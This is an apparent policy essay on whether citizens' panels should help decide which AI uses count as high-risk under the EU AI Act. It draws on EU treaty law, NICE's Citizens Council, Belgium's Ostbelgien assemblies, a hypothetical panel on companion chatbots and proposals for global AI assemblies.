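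Travel, facilitators and interpretation between up to 24 official languages would probably cost several times as much as the fees.

The demands on a panel rise with its power because its mistakes become harder to undo. If a checking panel objects to an entry for a poor reason, officials lose a few months reviewing it again. When a panel makes the final decision, a poor choice leaves companies with needless duties or people unprotected until organisers can convene another panel.

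Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose binding panels called "consent assemblies", in which people drawn by lot would decide for everyone affected whether a company may use their data, for example to train an AI model. They argue that individual consent has failed because few people read the notices and because one person's data often reveals something about others. Nobody has yet run such an assembly. Their argument also applies only partly to risk tiers, because a binding panel on Annex III would take over a decision that belongs to elected legislators, not one that individuals make badly.

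### What EU law permits

A binding panel would almost certainly need a change to the EU treaties. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament and the Council delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must set the essential elements in the law itself. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that essential elements include political choices between conflicting interests and rules that interfere so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature has to be involved.

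This is why the Commission may add a use to one of the eight areas of Annex III but may not create a ninth. Article 290 also allows delegation only to the Commission, so the legislature could not use it to let a panel amend the list.

The Meroni doctrine limits the powers an EU institution can delegate to outside bodies. It comes from a case decided in 1958, in which the Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged its bill under a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left the scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. In 2014 the Court read the doctrine more generously and let the EU's financial markets authority restrict short selling in emergencies,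 because the law set precise conditions for doing so.

Legislators could try to satisfy Meroni by binding a panel to equally precise conditions. But tighter conditions would leave the panel less room for value judgements, which are the reason for convening it. The Commission also could not promise to adopt whatever a panel decided, because the treaties forbid its members to take instructions from any outside body. Similarly, participatory processes in Belgium must remain consultative because only elected representatives have the power to decide, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Laenderbericht Belgien* (2024).

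The other three roles need no treaty change, provided that the Commission or the legislature keeps the final decision. Article 112(11) of the AI Act already gives them a legal basis by calling for a "participative methodology" that covers uses in Annex III, new areas for the Annex, the list of bans and the list of systems with transparency duties. The European Commission met this requirement in its first review without a citizen panel. The AI Office could write a panel and a duty to respond into the methodology without any new law, but it is not obliged to do either. The next assessment was due in 2026, and the Commission's plans for it mention national authorities and contact points but no citizens, so a panel could contribute to the 2027 review at the earliest.

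A country that has not yet written its AI law has more freedom in how it uses a citizen panel. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* urged the British government to pass an AI bill that bans the most dangerous uses and regulates others according to risk. A British panel could meet to discuss the criteria for high risk before anyone drafts the list of high-risk uses.

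### NICE: lay people on values, experts on cases

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments England's health service should fund. Its experts can estimate what a drug costs and how much health it brings, but they also have to decide whose health should count for more. NICE considered its advisory bodies well qualified to judge the science but thought they had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on patients. So in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, whose makeup largely matched that of the population. Members served three-year terms, and a third left each year.

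Haslam (2016), in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*, sets out the procedure from the position of NICE's chair:

1. An expert committee runs into a value question while working on guidance, and NICE puts the question to the Council.
2. Members hear experts who disagree, work through exercises and agree on a report.
3. NICE publishes the report for comment.
4. The NICE board discusses the report and the comments, and decides how to use them. What it accepts can go into a document of principles called *Social Value Judgements*.
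5. Expert committees apply the principles to individual treatments. The Council has no say at this stage.

NICE committees can use the principles to justify departing from a cost threshold. NICE measures what a treatment costs for each additional year of life in full health. Committees must explain a decision to reject a treatment that costs less than £20,000 on this measure, or to accept one that costs more than £20,000 to £30,000. Under a similar arrangement for AI, specialists would estimate how often a system causes harm, then apply the panel's criteria to uses near the boundary of the high-risk tier.

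NICE did not always follow its Citizens Council closely. In the Council's *Rule of rescue*, 21 of 27 members said that NICE should apply the "rule of rescue", the urge to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost, in certain exceptional cases. NICE decided against a formal rule. Its clinical director, Peter Littlejohns, explained that the general guidance already allowed for exceptions, according to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. Since both sides accepted exceptions and differed over whether to write them into a rule, The Pharma Letter's *Call to abolish UK's "barbaric" National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008) was too harsh in reporting that NICE had ignored its own Council.

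NICE and its Citizens Council were closer on severity of illness. In 2008 the Council voted 24 to 2 for taking severity into account, and NICE's committees did give it special weight. In *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011) stress that the Council was only one source of NICE's values, alongside government policy, research and the committees' own experience, and that the board made the final decisions. The four researchers, three of whom had held posts at NICE or on its committees, also found that NICE's principles on fairness were much less specific than those on cost, with little guidance on how to balance the two.

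A panel on AI criteria could easily be just as vague. If members said only that dependence on a system matters, they would repeat what Article 7 already tells the Commission to consider. They would help officials more by comparing specific harms, for example by deciding whether wrongly investigating a few people for fraud is worse than giving many pupils slightly low marks.

The Council also shrank. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that members would originally meet for three days twice a year at £150 a day, costing about £27,000 a year in fees. Patients' representatives called it a "toothless tiger" before it had met. By 2016 members met for two days a year, and their latest report was two years old. NICE has since held separate public workshops on particular subjects under the name NICE Listens, and has used the findings from one subject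 in its framework for choosing topics. A panel that depends on a regulator's goodwill can gradually lose its role without anyone formally abolishing it.

### Belgium: a council that sets the agenda

The permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking region has a firmer legal basis. The region has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which makes laws on matters such as education and health. Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*, trace the idea to a 2017 panel of 20 residents on childcare, which politicians judged a success. Fourteen experts, including Niessen and Reuchamps, then designed a permanent system in three days without involving ordinary citizens, and parliament adopted it unanimously in February 2019.

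The 24 council members, who have all sat in an earlier assembly, serve for 18 months. Each year they collect ideas from residents, parties and the government before choosing a topic. The new assembly looks for consensus or, failing that, a four-fifths majority, and attaches minority opinions to its report.

Parliament must respond to the assembly's recommendations in three public committee sessions. Assembly members present them at the first. The committee and the minister then write an opinion on each recommendation and discuss it with the members at the second. The third, a year later, is for reporting progress. Politicians may reject every recommendation, but they must explain why.

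East Belgium's parliament can reject recommendations from its citizens' assemblies, but it adopted 41 from the first four in whole or modified form, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had an effect. One led to scholarships for trainee nurses, who must repay the money if they go on to work elsewhere. The article doesn't give the total number of recommendations from the four assemblies, so the overall adoption rate can't be calculated. It attributes 20 changes to the housing assembly, but according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*, there was no official breakdown of that assembly's results.

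The most visible result of the Ostbelgien assemblies is a ban on smartphones in schools. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Other European school systems restricted phones in the same years, so the assemblies may have hastened the ban without being its main cause.

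*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) describes problems in the model's first five years. Early assemblies often asked for things that already existed or made requests too vague to become law. Organisers now encourage members to explain their reasons, so that lawmakers can use the idea even if they can't use the wording. Following up several reports at once overloaded the staff and the council, and parliament cut the plan from as many as three assemblies a year to about one. Parliament also gained the right to have its cross-party leadership supply at least one topic. This makes parliament more likely to use the advice, but it gives politicians back some control over the agenda.

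An EU version of the Ostbelgien model could copy the legal duty to respond, the progress report after a year and former members' control of the agenda, but not the region's small scale. Politicians there mostly have other jobs and meet residents all the time, yet only half the population had heard of the system in April 2020, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2022). A council of 24 could not include one person from each of the 27 member states. Such a council could check Annex III and choose what needs another look, but a larger panel would have to make the recommendations.

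### A panel on companion chatbots

Suppose the AI Office adds a panel to its 2027 review and asks it whether companion chatbots belong in Annex III. In 2026 the Commission decided to rely on existing rules and monitor them. The office recruits 100 people by stratified lottery, without naming the topic in the invitation, and they meet over three weekends in the spring.

The first weekend covers facts and law. An official explains which rules already apply and what the high-risk duties would add. Researchers present the evidence on how many people use AI companions, for how long and with what effects, and say what is still unknown. The organisers ask providers for usage data and publish the names of those that refuse.

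On the second weekend, members question people with a stake in the answer: a user whose AI companion eased their loneliness, the family of someone who came to harm, a therapist, a large provider and a small developer. Members also call their own witnesses. The safeguards against capture apply throughout.

On the third weekend they vote. Article 7 requires a comparison with a use already on the list, so the question has to contain one. AI that reads people's emotions is a sensible choice, because some companions do this and may already count as high risk for that reason. The question could be: "Is the risk to health or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from AI that reads people's emotions?" Members answer privately for three kinds of chatbot and give their main reason. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

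| Kind of chatbot | Yes | No | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions open to under-18s | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| Companions for adults only | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| Self-help bots that are not medical devices | 66 | 20 | 14 |

The panel would recommend stricter treatment for AI companions that children can use, and publish the split vote on those for adults without a recommendation. The vote on self-help bots is a clear majority but falls short of the four-fifths that the Belgian assemblies require, so the organisers would need to set the threshold before anyone votes.

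A duty to respond would then require the Commission to answer three questions on each kind of chatbot:

- Does it accept the panel's comparison? If not, it should say whether it disputes a fact or weighs the harm differently.
- Which legal route is open, a delegated act or a change to the law itself?
- If it prefers to wait, what evidence would change its mind, and when will it look again?

For children's AI companions, the Commission might accept that the risk is comparable, explain that no existing area covers it and promise to propose a new one. It might also refuse, for example because age checks had already kept most children away. But it could no longer answer only that it would monitor the issue. The Act does not require the Commission to respond in this way, so the duty would rest on its own promise until the legislature wrote it into law.

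Three months would be a reasonable deadline for responding to a panel's recommendations. The British government has two months to answer a parliamentary committee. In Belgium, politicians took from early October to mid-December 2020 to produce a 30-page opinion on the first assembly's recommendations.

### Whether panels are too slow for AI

Critics can point out that AI products change within months, while a full cycle of the Belgian assembly, from choosing a topic to the last follow-up, can take close to two years. Residents have until 18 December 2026 to suggest topics for the autumn 2027 assembly, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*. If the EU worked this way, a panel probably couldn't consider a product launched in January 2027 until 2028.

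Most of that time passes before and after the meetings. The region's eighth assembly, with about 30 members (BRF's *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*), met five times between September and November 2026 and produced 13 recommendations on land use. A public committee session will discuss them on 14 December (BRF's *13 Empfehlungen*). Organisers could shorten the time outside the meetings by recruiting members in advance and leaving the topic open until a few weeks before the first meeting.

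The Commission's own process also takes time. Its first review, published in May 2026, used incident reports up to May 2025. A panel that needed six months from invitation to report would not delay a yearly review if it started early enough.

The objection is stronger in emergencies, such as the spread of sexual deepfakes before the July 2026 ban. Waiting for a panel would have left more people exposed to abuse, so urgent measures should come first, with a panel reviewing them afterwards.

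Verdicts on products can also go out of date. If members voted on text-only AI companions in spring, a provider might release one with a voice and a long memory by autumn. Officials could still apply the panel's reasons to the new product. If members had objected to children becoming dependent, that concern would be stronger, whereas an objection to bad medical advice might no longer hold. The pace of change is therefore a reason to have panels set criteria rather than write binding lists, which nobody could change until the panel met again.

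### Global assemblies on AI

Two campaigns want citizens' assemblies above the level of any country or the EU. Landemore and Tang published their proposal in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower frontier AI development. They argue that neither companies nor governments can slow down alone, because each fears that a rival will pull ahead.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets a small but certain meal, and everyone else goes hungry. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each lab, racing ahead is worth a certain 6, and slowing down while the other races is worth nothing. A lab should then slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, so it needs assurance about its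 rival but doesn't have to be forced.

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators have begun to provide verification, but the labs bring them in and set the risk thresholds they use, which will not reassure a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of labs and governments.

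The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead while the rival slows down were worth 12, a lab would race even if it were certain of the rival's restraint, and no witness could help. Lay people could judge whether an agreed pace is acceptable, but they lack the expertise to inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators whose word is in doubt. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust whoever ran the lottery, funded it and chose the experts. And because the panel would be independent of governments, none would have promised to act on its result.

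The Citizens' Track on AI campaign has the broader aim of making local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and the non-profit Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, submitted recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies.

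Local assemblies can reach people whom a single global lottery would miss, but without common rules on recruitment and evidence, any group could call its meeting an assembly and send in the result. Some supporters also have a commercial interest, including Missions Publiques, which organised the two EU technology panels. The UN forum writes no binding rules, so governments could listen to the citizens' reports and change nothing.
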